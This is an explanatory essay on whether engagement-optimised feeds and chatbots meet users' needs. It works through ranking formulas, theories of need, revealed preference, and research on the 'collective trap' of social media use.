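# Do engagement-optimising systems meet users' needs or only optimise partial proxies of them?

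## What do these systems optimise, and what do people come to them for?

An *engagement-optimising system* is software whose outputs a company selects or trains to increase some measure of *engagement*. Engagement is observable use, such as clicks, time spent, replies, likes and return visits. Social media feeds and video platforms are familiar examples. Both use a *recommender system*, which chooses and orders the items a user sees. Developers can also tune AI chatbots to increase engagement.

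People open these products for reasons other than engagement, such as to get an answer, rest at the end of the day, find company, or hear that a rash is probably harmless. Engagement then serves as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what matters. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), the computer scientist Kristina Lerman writes that developers assume behaviour is a useful guide to what users want, need or value. She considers this assumption imperfect. If she is right, engagement is at best a *partial proxy*, one that reflects only some of what matters to the user. How much it leaves out depends on what the systems measure and what counts as a need.

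### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens X, formerly Twitter, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. These figures come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the ranking code that X has published. For each candidate, a model makes about sixty predictions, including how likely that person is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it.

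The estimates rest on the past behaviour of similar people. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on algorithmic filtering, quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's version of the question that most such systems try to answer: "How did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?" The software then multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

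score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + …

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so a high predicted chance of any of them pushes a post down.

In this example, a woman has moved to a new city where she knows hardly anyone, and she opens an app at eleven at night because she is lonely. The app could put either of two posts at the top of her feed: a photograph from a former colleague she follows or a quarrel between strangers. The weights below are those JOPR reports for X, but the predictions are invented.

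| Predicted quantity | Weight | Photograph: prediction | Photograph: contribution | Quarrel: prediction | Quarrel: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.08 | 0.400 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 5 | 0.020 | 25 | 0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.247 | | 0.413 |

X multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.75, which lowers the quarrel's score to 0.310. The quarrel still ranks first, although she is five times as likely to like the photograph. If the colleague followed her back, X would add 15 to the photograph's reply weight, as it does for original posts between people who follow each other. The photograph's reply term would rise from 0.100 to 0.400 and its total to 0.547. It would then rank first, although the value of each post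 to her would not have changed.

Readers of the code have often missed that the weights apply to predicted probabilities. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes comes from dividing the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. But as JOPR explains, the formula doesn't count reports. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large multiplier to influence the ranking.

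The walk-through's author read the code with the help of AI, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The form of the calculation is standard, though. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the same weighted combination. The paper gives LinkedIn's mission as making professionals more productive and successful. It names two of the actions the feed optimises: lingering on a post beyond a set time, and liking, commenting on or sharing it. A professional who lingers may be learning something, but the formula records only that they lingered.

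Instagram ranks posts by predicted actions, and it chooses the weight of each action mainly by measuring other forms of engagement, including visits to the app. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Baseline and Incremental* that Meta tunes the weights through an automated search on live users, aiming to improve a few top-level metrics. They judge most new ranking terms first on sessions, meaning separate visits to the app, because sessions are their best stand-in for daily active users. They also consider sessions the hardest metric to inflate by reordering posts, since each session requires a new decision to come back.

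Chen and colleagues report that Instagram's prediction that a viewer will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with that viewer's own past rate of liking. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the person's habit and would be the same for almost any post. They keep the habitual part, because they consider a habitual liker's likes real engagement, and add a separately weighted term for how far the prediction for a given post exceeds it. In one live test, they applied this method to the predicted chance that a viewer shares a post outside Instagram. Users whose feed included both terms shared 59% more posts outside the app than users whose feed ignored that prediction. They also opened 0.088% more sessions, a small gain but one that matters to the company at Instagram's size.

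Meta has accepted less time spent on Instagram in exchange for a gain in another metric. It launched another term, based on the chance that a viewer taps "See more" under a recommended post, because the term produced a 0.63% rise in a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. The launch reduced time spent in the feed by 0.118%. Of the metrics used to judge launches, that measure of interest is probably the closest to the viewer's own opinion, but none of them measures how the viewer was after closing the app.

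A chatbot writes its answers instead of sorting a list, so developers can train it to write more of what people approve of, as shown by a thumbs-up or a choice between two drafts. They can also train it to give the kinds of reply after which users come back, or keep whichever version of the chatbot brings more users back.

### What counts as a need

Much of the philosophical disagreement about needs starts from a point of grammar. If someone says that Mary needs a hat, it makes sense to ask what for, and the answer may be that she wants to avoid sunburn. The same question sounds odd if someone says that the baby needs its diaper changed. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Mary's need is *instrumental* because the hat is necessary for some further end. Instrumental needs can serve almost any end, as when an arsonist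 needs a match. The baby's need is for something a human being must have to avoid harm, which the philosopher David Wiggins calls a categorical need and others call a *basic* one. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, contrasts the need for a friend with the need for a match to light a cigarette, and argues that having a need for something means that the quality of one's life depends on it in a certain way.

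A *need* of either kind is something a person must have in order to reach a goal or avoid harm, whether or not they want it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to reset a router has an instrumental need, which is met once the instructions work. The woman at eleven at night has a basic need for company, and it is harder to tell when an app has met it.

Her loneliness is the *underlying state*, the lasting condition that brought her to the app. An amusing half hour may give her *felt relief*, a short improvement in mood, without making her less lonely. Philosophers distinguish standing needs from present ones, using sleep as an example. Everyone needs sleep in general, but only someone who has gone without it needs a bed now. Everyone likewise has a standing need for company, and she also has a present one because she is short of it tonight.

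The political philosopher Brian Barry objected that talk of needs adds nothing, because a need is important only because of the end it serves. This is a serious objection to moral theories that base obligations on need. It is less serious for a question about apps, because we can name the end, such as making a user less lonely, and ask whether using the app achieves it.

Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with need:

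- A *want* is a pull towards something. She may want to go on scrolling and need to sleep, much as young children want food other than the food they need.
- A *preference* ranks one option above another. If she taps the quarrel and skips the photograph, she may have preferred it at that moment, from what was on the screen. Economists who infer preferences from choices in this way speak of *revealed preference*.
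- *Satisfaction* is her own verdict on what she got. She can rate the evening highly and be as lonely as before.
- *Welfare* is how well things go for her overall, which takes in her sleep, her work and her friendships as well as tonight's mood.

Lerman asks researchers to draw a similar distinction between what people do, what they prefer and what they value, and warns that researchers who conflate the three may mistake engagement for welfare.

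The border between needs and wants moves over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that refrigeration, central heating and internet access were once only wants, and a sceptic may suspect that a need is just a desire that society has come to expect will be met. Someone also has to decide what people need. James Griffin gives the example of a group of scholars who must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment. The equipment has the better claim to be a need because it protects their health, but it would be strange to install it when they would rather have the books. A company that overrode its users' choices in the name of their needs would face the same complaint of paternalism, and in at least some cases the complaint would be fair.

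### Needs and satisfiers

Separating a need from the means of meeting it resolves some of the disagreement over the list of needs. This distinction is central to *Human Scale Development* (1989), a work on development policy in Latin America by the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef and his co-authors. It proposes nine fundamental needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. It holds that these are the same in every culture and period, and that only the *satisfiers* differ. A satisfier is a thing or activity that people use to meet a need, such as food for subsistence or study for understanding, and it may succeed, fail or only seem to succeed. When a Bedouin claims to need camels and a young New Yorker claims to need good internet access, both are naming satisfiers on this account, and the underlying needs could be identical.

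One satisfier may serve several needs, and one need may require several satisfiers. A satisfier's effect also depends on how people carry it out. A mother who breast-feeds her baby meets its needs for subsistence, protection, affection and identity together, while a more mechanical feeding may supply little beyond the food. Similarly, the same "How are you?" may meet different needs depending on whether it comes from the former colleague or an automated reminder.

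Idleness is on the list, so rest counts as a need in its own right. A person who watches silly videos for an hour after a hard shift may be getting what she came for, so critics of feeds can't assume that all light entertainment leaves people's needs unmet.

Max-Neef and his co-authors sort satisfiers into five types, of which the *pseudo-satisfier* matters most for apps. It produces a false sense that a need has been met, and they say it may, before too long, destroy the possibility of meeting the need at all. It usually reaches people through advertising or other persuasion. One of their examples is status symbols, which falsely satisfy the need for identity. The definition contains two claims that need separate evidence. The quarrel between strangers might make the woman feel she is among people while leaving her just as alone, in which case the satisfaction would be false. Whether it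 also spoils her chances of finding company depends on what the hours in the app replace. It may if she would otherwise have telephoned her sister, but it probably doesn't if she would have been alone doing nothing.

An *inhibiting satisfier* meets one need, usually to excess, and in doing so curtails others. Max-Neef put commercial television in this group because it supplies leisure at the expense of understanding, creation and identity. A *synergic satisfier* helps meet several needs at once, as a long conversation with a colleague might. The remaining types are the *singular satisfier*, which meets one need without affecting the rest, and the *destroyer*, which people adopt in the name of a need, typically protection, but which ruins the chance of meeting it.

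*Understanding Max-Neef's model of human needs as a practical toolkit* (2023) reports that the model is still fairly widely used after 35 years, which shows that practitioners find it useful but is little evidence that its list of needs is correct. Max-Neef and his co-authors concede that the empirical evidence is too thin to establish that the nine needs are constant across history and culture, and they offer the classification as provisional. Their examples of pseudo-satisfiers, which include formal democracy and charity, are also quite political. Calling something a pseudo-satisfier is therefore a hypothesis about its effects that needs checking.

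Psychologists often work with a shorter list. *Self-determination theory*, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards, names three basic psychological needs. *Autonomy* is the sense that one's actions are one's own, *competence* is the sense of being effective at what one does, and *relatedness* is the sense of being connected to other people, caring for them and mattering to them. Deci and Ryan hold that people do worse when any of these needs goes unmet, whatever they want. The lonely woman is short of relatedness. Using the app may also affect her competence, if she learns a recipe from a video, or her autonomy, if she is still on it at one in the morning when she had meant to stop at midnight.

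### Gratifications sought and obtained

Researchers studying newspapers, radio and television drew a related distinction. In the *uses and gratifications* approach, they study what people use media for, and early practitioners mostly produced lists of motives. Palmgreen and Rayburn (1979), in *Uses and Gratifications and Exposure To Public Television*, complained that researchers kept failing to separate *gratifications sought*, what people hope to get from a medium, from *gratifications obtained*, what they get. Their study compared what respondents looked for in television generally with what they thought they received. According to a textbook account from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, researchers expect high satisfaction, appreciation and attention when people obtain noticeably more than they sought.

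Researchers have since applied the approach to social media, streaming services and mobile apps, but it still has critics. AURA Lab's *Uses and Gratifications* records the complaint that early versions listed needs without explaining their origins or predicting behaviour, and the reply that separating gratifications sought from those obtained restores some predictive power. Measuring both is better than logging viewing hours, which shows neither what someone hoped for nor what she received. But both measures depend on what people perceive. If the woman sought company and says she got it, a researcher would record a match even if a pseudo-satisfier had produced the feeling. To tell the difference, the researcher would also have to measure her loneliness, preferably some weeks later.

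### Four relations between engagement and need

Suppose the app logs forty minutes of use, several replies and a return visit the following night. At least four stories fit that record.

In one, engagement tracks the need. She comments on the colleague's photograph, he answers, and they talk until nearly midnight. She has company for most of the forty minutes, and she comes back the next night because he is there. A system that learned to produce more evenings like this would meet her need by optimising its metric.

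Engagement may also track only part of what a person needs. A user who trades jokes with strangers under a post gets some rest and a little company, and her minutes and replies reflect that. But no one in the thread would notice if she stopped turning up. The app can increase her minutes and replies for a long time without anyone there getting to know her.

How long she watches may also be unrelated to how lonely she feels. Perhaps she watches videos out of habit, and how long she stays depends on how long they are. She would then have been just as lonely after ten minutes as after forty, so a longer session would not be evidence for or against the app.

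In the last story, engagement rises because the need is unmet. Each visit lifts her mood for a few minutes, the loneliness returns, and she opens the app again. If she had found companionship, she would have put the phone down earlier and opened the app less often. By its own measure, the company would have counted a change that helped her as a failure.

Which of these relations holds can vary between users of the same app, or from night to night for one user, so an average over millions of people mixes them in unknown proportions. Instagram's 0.088% gain in sessions is compatible with all four.

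## Why not let people's choices say what they need?

A defender of engagement can accept that it records only behaviour and still prefer it to the alternatives. A woman who opens an app at eleven at night knows how tired she is, whom she misses and what else she could be doing, while the company knows almost none of this. If she stays for forty minutes instead of going to bed, she probably has a reason, and an outsider who calls the evening wasted knows less about her situation than she does.

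### The case for trusting choices

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea behind revealed preference in 1938 to study consumers without making claims about unobservable feelings. If a shopper takes apples when she could have had pears for the same money, the economist records that she prefers apples and checks whether her later choices are consistent with this. Concluding that apples are good for her takes a further assumption, which some economists make true by definition. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend this practice in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Under this definition, a change improves someone's welfare if and only if she would choose it, so finding that she was lonelier afterwards would not show otherwise. People who defend social media usually make the bolder, more testable claim that choices are good evidence of how well people's lives are going.

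Companies rely on the same inference when they tune a feed, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe as looking at what users do to learn what they want. They find it reasonable for someone who keeps weighing the next post against whatever else she could be doing, because she would stay only if she were still getting something out of it. But they doubt that people always browse like this. For example, a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may be hoping the host will move it, and a host who mistakes the empty bowl for a request for more will refill it.

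Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, made the industry's case in *You and the Algorithm* (2021). He objected that critics portray users as powerless victims without free will. He held that people have a profound impulse to use the internet for social connection, that personalised services have let them communicate on a scale never seen before, and that advertising lets billions use these services for free. He conceded that people will become comfortable with ranking systems only if they can see more of how the systems work and have more informed control over them.

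That concession matters because Clegg's argument depends on how much control people have now. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* objects that he assumes rational users who make informed decisions. Meta has published lists of what its ranking models try to predict. According to Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed*, the Instagram list includes how likely someone is to spend more than 15 seconds in a session and how long they will view the next two posts. A user who wanted to see less of something she habitually looks at would have to work against those predictions.

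Defenders also expect competition to punish a company that disappoints people. Some of the best evidence for this comes from shopping. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly and co-authors, studied a large online retailer that randomly gave some customers a personalised ranking of products and others a standard list of bestsellers. Customers with personalised rankings searched more and bought more. A retailer can use personalisation to steer people towards whatever earns it the most, and the researchers' model of how people search showed that this one did give some weight to profit. Personalisation still substantially raised *consumer surplus*, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay. The researchers suggest that a retailer may have good reason to serve its customers if it wants to keep them. In a study of hotel rankings, the economist Aaron Kaye also found that personalisation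 raised consumer surplus as long as hotels did not adjust their prices.

These results are encouraging, but the retailer study measures benefit with a model that infers what shoppers value from what they search for and buy, so it assumes revealed preference and can't test it. The assumption is also safer for buying a lamp than for scrolling a feed, because the buyer sees the price beforehand and lives with the lamp for years, whereas someone scrolling isn't told in advance how much time it will take. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, also note that the gains Donnelly and co-authors found were uneven among shoppers.

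Uğurel and Yabe give an example of what a choice leaves out. Someone follows an influencer's tip to a highly rated restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and ends up wishing she had gone to a nearby café. Her choice shows what she expected of the evening, because she made it before she knew how the evening would go. They also warn that two people who visit the same places may value those visits quite differently, which is a problem for a feed that predicts what one person wants from the behaviour of similar people.

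### Heavy use and rational addiction

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that even compulsive use, which looks like the obvious counterexample, can be a rational choice. In their model, each use of an addictive product adds to a stock of past consumption. A larger stock makes the next use more attractive and, if the product is harmful, leaves the person worse off at any given level of use. She foresees both effects, but may still take up the habit because the benefits come early and she discounts the later harms. Once she has the habit, stopping would hurt. Becker and Murphy accepted that many addicts are unhappy, but thought that unhappiness often leads people to addiction and that they would be even unhappier if someone took the product away.

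The lonely woman might fit this description. She might know that scrolling every night will make other company harder to find, and still judge the comfort worth it this winter. If so, evidence that heavy users feel bad would not show that they had made a mistake.

Such evidence appears in a legal brief by the attorney general of Tennessee, which the Taipei Times (2025) quotes in a review of a later book by Clegg. The brief describes research on teenagers' mental health that Meta commissioned in 2019. The researchers told the company that teenagers were "hooked despite how it makes them feel". Lawyers picked that sentence to win a case, so it is a poor guide to how common the experience was, but it does show that people working for Meta had seen heavy use and bad feelings go together. Becker and Murphy could accept the finding and deny that it proves the teenagers chose wrongly, although their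 model of a far-sighted planner is harder to believe of a fourteen-year-old.

If addicts look ahead, as their theory assumes, they should cut down now when they expect the price to rise next year. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found that pattern in American cigarette sales. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi later showed that smokers who look ahead but struggle with self-control would behave the same way. Signs of foresight are therefore weak evidence that a habit serves the person who has it. A better test is whether people want their own access restricted. That would count against the theory, because a rational addict has nothing to gain from losing an option.

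### The price of quitting

Free services are hard for economists to value because national accounts mostly record what people pay. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers addressed this problem in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019) by offering people money to give up a service. The smallest payment someone accepts is a measure of what access is worth to them.

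People might exaggerate, so researchers often attach a lottery to the question. Suppose a month of Instagram is worth $50 to someone. She states her minimum, and a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her minimum, she has to deactivate her account for that amount. Her best strategy is to tell the truth. If she claims $70 and the computer draws $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she claims $30 and the computer draws $40, she has to quit for less than the account is worth to her.

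Aral, Benzell and colleagues surveyed 19,923 American users of four platforms in two waves, using this method and a related one (*Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, 2025). On average, people valued a month of Facebook at $101, Instagram at $91, LinkedIn at $87 and X at $78. The researchers estimate that each platform generates between $53 billion and $215 billion of consumer surplus a year in the United States.

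Some of the detail also favours the defenders. People who were looking for work valued LinkedIn more than other people did, and Facebook less, as one would expect if they valued the platforms as a means to an end. People who spent more time on a platform asked for more money to leave it, so time spent does seem to track the value users put on it. But this compares different people, so it doesn't show that a ranking change that keeps someone on the platform ten minutes longer each evening also makes it more valuable to them.

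The study also found that people most valued connections to those they live with, and put much less value on connections to people they never meet in person, especially on Facebook. Yet Aral and colleagues attribute only 8.1% to 23.7% of a platform's total value to users' direct connections, and their estimates suggest that this share varies widely between people. Someone who opens an app for company may therefore mostly be getting something other than company.

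### The collective trap

All these figures compare having an account with losing it while everyone else keeps theirs. That comparison misleads if other people's use makes life worse for anyone who stays out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, write the wellbeing that a person gets from a product as u(x, X). Here x is 1 if she uses the product and 0 if she doesn't, and X is the share of other people who use it. For a free product they distinguish two measures:

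individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

product market surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

The individual surplus compares using the app with not using it while others do. The product market surplus compares using the app with no one using it. Economists usually assume that other people's use makes no difference to a non-user (u(0, X) = 0), which makes the two measures equal.

They come apart in an invented case with two people, the woman and her former colleague. The numbers are dollars of benefit per month.

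| | He uses the app | He stays off |
|---|---|---|
| She uses the app | −10 for each | 5 for her, −65 for him |
| She stays off | −65 for her, 5 for him | 0 for each |

If he uses the app, she loses $10 by using it too and $65 by staying off. If he stays off, she gains $5 by using it. He faces the same choice, so both use the app and each loses $10, although neither would lose anything if both stayed off. If researchers asked how much she would need to be paid to quit while he stayed, they would find a benefit of $55. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which people use a product even though they would be better off if no one did.

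They tested the idea on American college students in the summer of 2023, and the *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2025. Students first stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept their accounts. The researchers then described a larger study in which they would ask all participating students at the same university to deactivate, and students stated the payment they would need in that case. Finally, each student chose between leaving everyone's account active and deactivating everyone's, including her own. Those who chose deactivation then said whether they would still choose it if they had to give up various sums of up to $200.

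To give the last choice consequences too, the researchers told students that if recruitment passed two-thirds of a university, one randomly selected student might decide for all the participants. The researchers would then pay each of the others the amount they required. The latest figures come from the team's policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
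| Average payment users need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users need to quit when researchers ask the others to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users included | $43 | $9 |
| Share of users who put a negative value on the app's presence on campus | 60% | 46% |
| Share of users who say they would prefer a world without it | 33% | 57% |

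The average TikTok user would want $55 to quit while others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone on campus to quit, themselves included. In the model, being the only one without TikTok is therefore $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. A standard valuation study would count the $55 as TikTok's benefit, but on average all of it comes from avoiding that loss. Among users who would prefer that the platform didn't exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

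A student in the trap may foresee everything correctly and have perfect self-control, and still be better off keeping her account. This makes the experiment a more serious challenge to revealed preference than the usual complaint about addiction, because people can choose sensibly from the options they have and still end up with a result many of them would pay to undo. A few students may also have had trouble with self-control. In the 2023 draft, 7% of TikTok users and 14% of Instagram users needed no payment to quit alone. Bursztyn and colleagues suspect that some of them wanted help staying away, though others may have cared little about the account.

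The evidence is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Fewer than half of Instagram users put a negative value on its presence, and $6 for four weeks is a small sum. The results also depend on how the question is asked. In the money questions, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's presence, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the two measures are highly correlated across individuals, but this doesn't explain why the percentages differ. Perhaps some people would like a month's break with fellow students but wouldn't want to abolish TikTok for good.

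The design also calls for caution. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users the researchers approached agreed to take part, and 42% of the Instagram users who refused said they didn't want to be without an account while their friends still had one, so the sample probably contains too many people who find it easy to leave. Students thought the large Instagram shutdown had about a 45% chance of going ahead, and Bursztyn's registry entry for the trial (2025) calls it a "hypothetical-valuation survey", although a lottery did select individuals for real deactivation. But students who thought the shutdown more likely put an even lower value on the platform, so doubts about whether it would happen don't seem to have produced the result.

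A generous student might also have voted for a shutdown because the researchers would then pay her classmates. The team ran the same experiment on navigation apps, where this motive would apply equally. Students put a large positive value on everyone keeping them, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. This makes both generosity and a general dislike of phones unlikely explanations. Some members of the team have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media.

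### When leaving is a weak check

Leaving a product works best as a check on it when users can tell that it has failed and have something better to turn to. Someone who follows a chatbot's instructions for resetting a router finds out within minutes whether they work. If they don't, she can try a search engine, and a company whose chatbot keeps giving bad instructions will lose her. In such a case, users' choices are reasonably good evidence of whether the product meets their needs.

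The lonely woman is in a different position, because if she closes the app, she has an empty flat and no one to call at that hour. Her staying shows only that the app is better than that. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for this in their account of a deliberate user, who compares each further post with whatever she would otherwise be doing. When the alternative is worth little to her, even a poor feed can keep her on the app for a long time. The people with the fewest alternatives may therefore look like the most satisfied customers, and a company could keep them without improving its app.

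A company can also raise demand by making it more unpleasant to go without its product. TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X doesn't show them full threads. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's green message bubbles, which mark out anyone who texts an iPhone user from another kind of phone. These features may have other purposes, but they all give people a reason to join that is unrelated to how good the product is for its users.

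Rival companies don't necessarily solve the problem. On every platform they studied, Aral and colleagues found that people value a connection more when they are also connected to the same person on another platform. They take this to suggest that the platforms complement one another. If so, an unhappy Instagram user may well start using a second app without leaving the first, and her dissatisfaction would put little pressure on Meta. Bursztyn and colleagues are also unsure that breaking the market into more platforms would free people from the trap.

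### Needs and informed preferences

Philosophers have a deeper disagreement about whether anything beyond a person's preferences could determine what is good for her. David Wiggins, in *Claims of Need* (1985), pointed out that what someone wants depends on how she thinks about it, while what she needs depends on how the world is. A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C even if he has never heard of it. On Wiggins's account, a person needs something in the strict sense if going without it will harm her in every realistic and morally acceptable version of her circumstances. The woman in the new city could need company even if she believes she is a natural loner.

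*Preference-satisfaction* theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Their defenders have a good answer to the example of the sailor, which is to count what he would want if he knew the facts. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their *true* preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to choosing well. On this view the sailor's true preference is for the vitamin, and a user's might be to stop at midnight.

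Once preference theorists have made this move, the two sides agree about most ordinary cases, and neither gives much support to engagement as a measure of welfare. A tap at eleven at night by someone who is tired and doesn't know what else she could have seen falls far short of Harsanyi's conditions. A company that defends its metrics by arguing that welfare consists in getting what one wants still has to show that clicks and minutes are close to what users would want on reflection.

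The theories disagree about a person who knows the facts and still chooses against her need. A novelist might understand what years of isolation do to people and choose them anyway to finish her books. Someone who follows Wiggins can say that she is going without something she needs but may be right to do so. On an informed-preference theory, she has lost nothing overall. Such cases are rare enough that most questions about feeds don't depend on them.

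Derek Parfit raised a problem for any theory that measures how well a life goes by adding up satisfied preferences. Suppose someone gives you a drug that brings no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, and then supplies the doses free for life. You would satisfy thousands of strong desires, but hardly anyone would think your life had improved. An app that creates an urge to check it and then satisfies that urge could score well on such a theory for the same reason. Parfit considered giving priority to preferences about how one's life goes as a whole. The last question in the trap experiment comes closer to capturing such preferences than a click does, because students had to say which kind of month they would rather have.

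Even considered preferences can mislead if someone has adjusted them to what she can get. Jon Elster called these *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which widowers were far more likely than widows to describe their health as poor. Sen thought the widows complained less because they had learned to expect little. Similarly, after a year of evenings with the app, the woman in the new city may no longer miss the friends she hasn't made, and may sincerely tell a researcher that she is content.

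Telling her more facts might not revive the desire, so adaptive preferences are a difficulty for informed-preference theories as well. But the label is easy to abuse, since almost everyone's tastes adjust to their circumstances. A man who moves to the country and stops missing the theatre hasn't necessarily lost anything. It helps to see what happens when the missing option returns. If the colleague invites her to dinner and she has a wonderful time, her earlier contentment was poor evidence of what she needed, but if she spends the dinner wishing she were at home, critics should accept her own view of what she needs.

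Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues apply similar doubts to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that a ranking of options leaves out much of the content of people's values, and that people can't always weigh those values on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help agree on those norms. People already judge one another by the norms of their roles. A librarian who hid the catalogue to keep readers coming back would be a bad librarian, even if visits rose. For a companion chatbot, the role itself is in dispute, because a friend, an entertainer and a therapist have different duties. The people with a stake may also disagree about the norms, and someone would then have to decide what the user is owed.

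### Who gets to decide

Any alternative to revealed preference can be accused of *paternalism*, which means overriding a competent adult's choice for her own good. John Stuart Mill's reasons for resisting paternalism still apply. A person cares more than anyone else about how her life goes and knows her circumstances best, and outsiders who interfere will often get it wrong. For example, a rule that closed an app at midnight would shut out a nurse who finishes her shift at one. A company with billions of users is particularly badly placed to override their choices, because its staff have met almost none of them and could easily pass off a commercial interest as care.

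The best reply is that a feed has no neutral setting. Someone has to decide how much more a predicted reply should count than a predicted like, and users don't make that decision. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make the same point about cafeterias, where someone has to put some food first in the line. An engineer who optimises for time spent has therefore also decided what to give people. The company could base that decision on what users say they want from the app. If the woman asks the app to stop showing her videos at midnight, she has set the limit herself and can change it.

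This reply still requires us to judge which of her wishes should count. Kleinberg and colleagues side with the patient, forward-looking part of a user against the impulsive part. That is usually sensible, but impulses are sometimes right, as when someone plans to work all evening but gives in and watches a comedy, which was what she needed.

The charge of paternalism is weaker in a collective trap, where a common rule could give people something they want but can't get alone. Thomas Schelling described hockey players who each went without a helmet to keep an edge, though many would have voted for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Students are more divided over TikTok and Instagram. Two in five TikTok users and more than half of Instagram users did not put a negative value on the platform, and a shutdown would take something from them for other people's benefit. Bursztyn and colleagues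 accept this. They doubt that broad restrictions on adults make sense and would prefer regulators to address the features that make people worse off for staying out. They suggest, for example, changing the default notification settings and letting anyone who misses the notifications switch them back on.

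## Can a platform tell from engagement whether the user is better off?

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of a company that cares nothing for advertising and wants only what the patient part of each user wants. The company has to choose what to show based almost entirely on what users do in the app. The researchers found that it can make users worse off while their sessions get steadily longer. They left out profit to isolate the harm a well-meaning company can do by assuming that what users do shows what they want.

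### Two selves and one feed

In the model, a user views items such as posts or videos one after another. If an item appeals to an impulsive part of her, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, a deliberate part of her decides, and she leaves if she has had enough. The deliberate part also decides whether to open the app, knowing she may stay longer than she means to.

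The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes, such as sleeping.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her deliberate part is still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's *span*.
- *p* is the chance that an item draws her on to the next one by impulse. They call this *moreishness*, and an item can have it whether or not it is any good.

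While she is interested, each item gives her v and costs her W, for a net gain of v − W. She loses interest with probability 1 − q after each item, so this part of the session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. If q is 0.8, for example, she has a one in five chance of losing interest each time and views five items on average. After that, items are worth nothing to her, but she can leave only when one fails to hook her. She views another p/(1 − p) items on average and loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives her expected benefit, S, and the expected length of her session, T:

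S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. The table shows some cases with W = 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per session (T) | Benefit to the user (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
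| As moreish as she will put up with | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish, with better items | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |

A company sees sessions grow from five items to six whether it makes its feed more moreish or makes it interesting for longer. The user loses a point of benefit from the first change and gains a point from the second, but an experiment that measures only session length won't reveal which change occurred, however many people take part.

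As the company keeps raising p, sessions get longer until p reaches 5/6. At that point she views ten items when she wanted five, and the wasted half of the session exactly cancels what she got from the rest. If p rises any further, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

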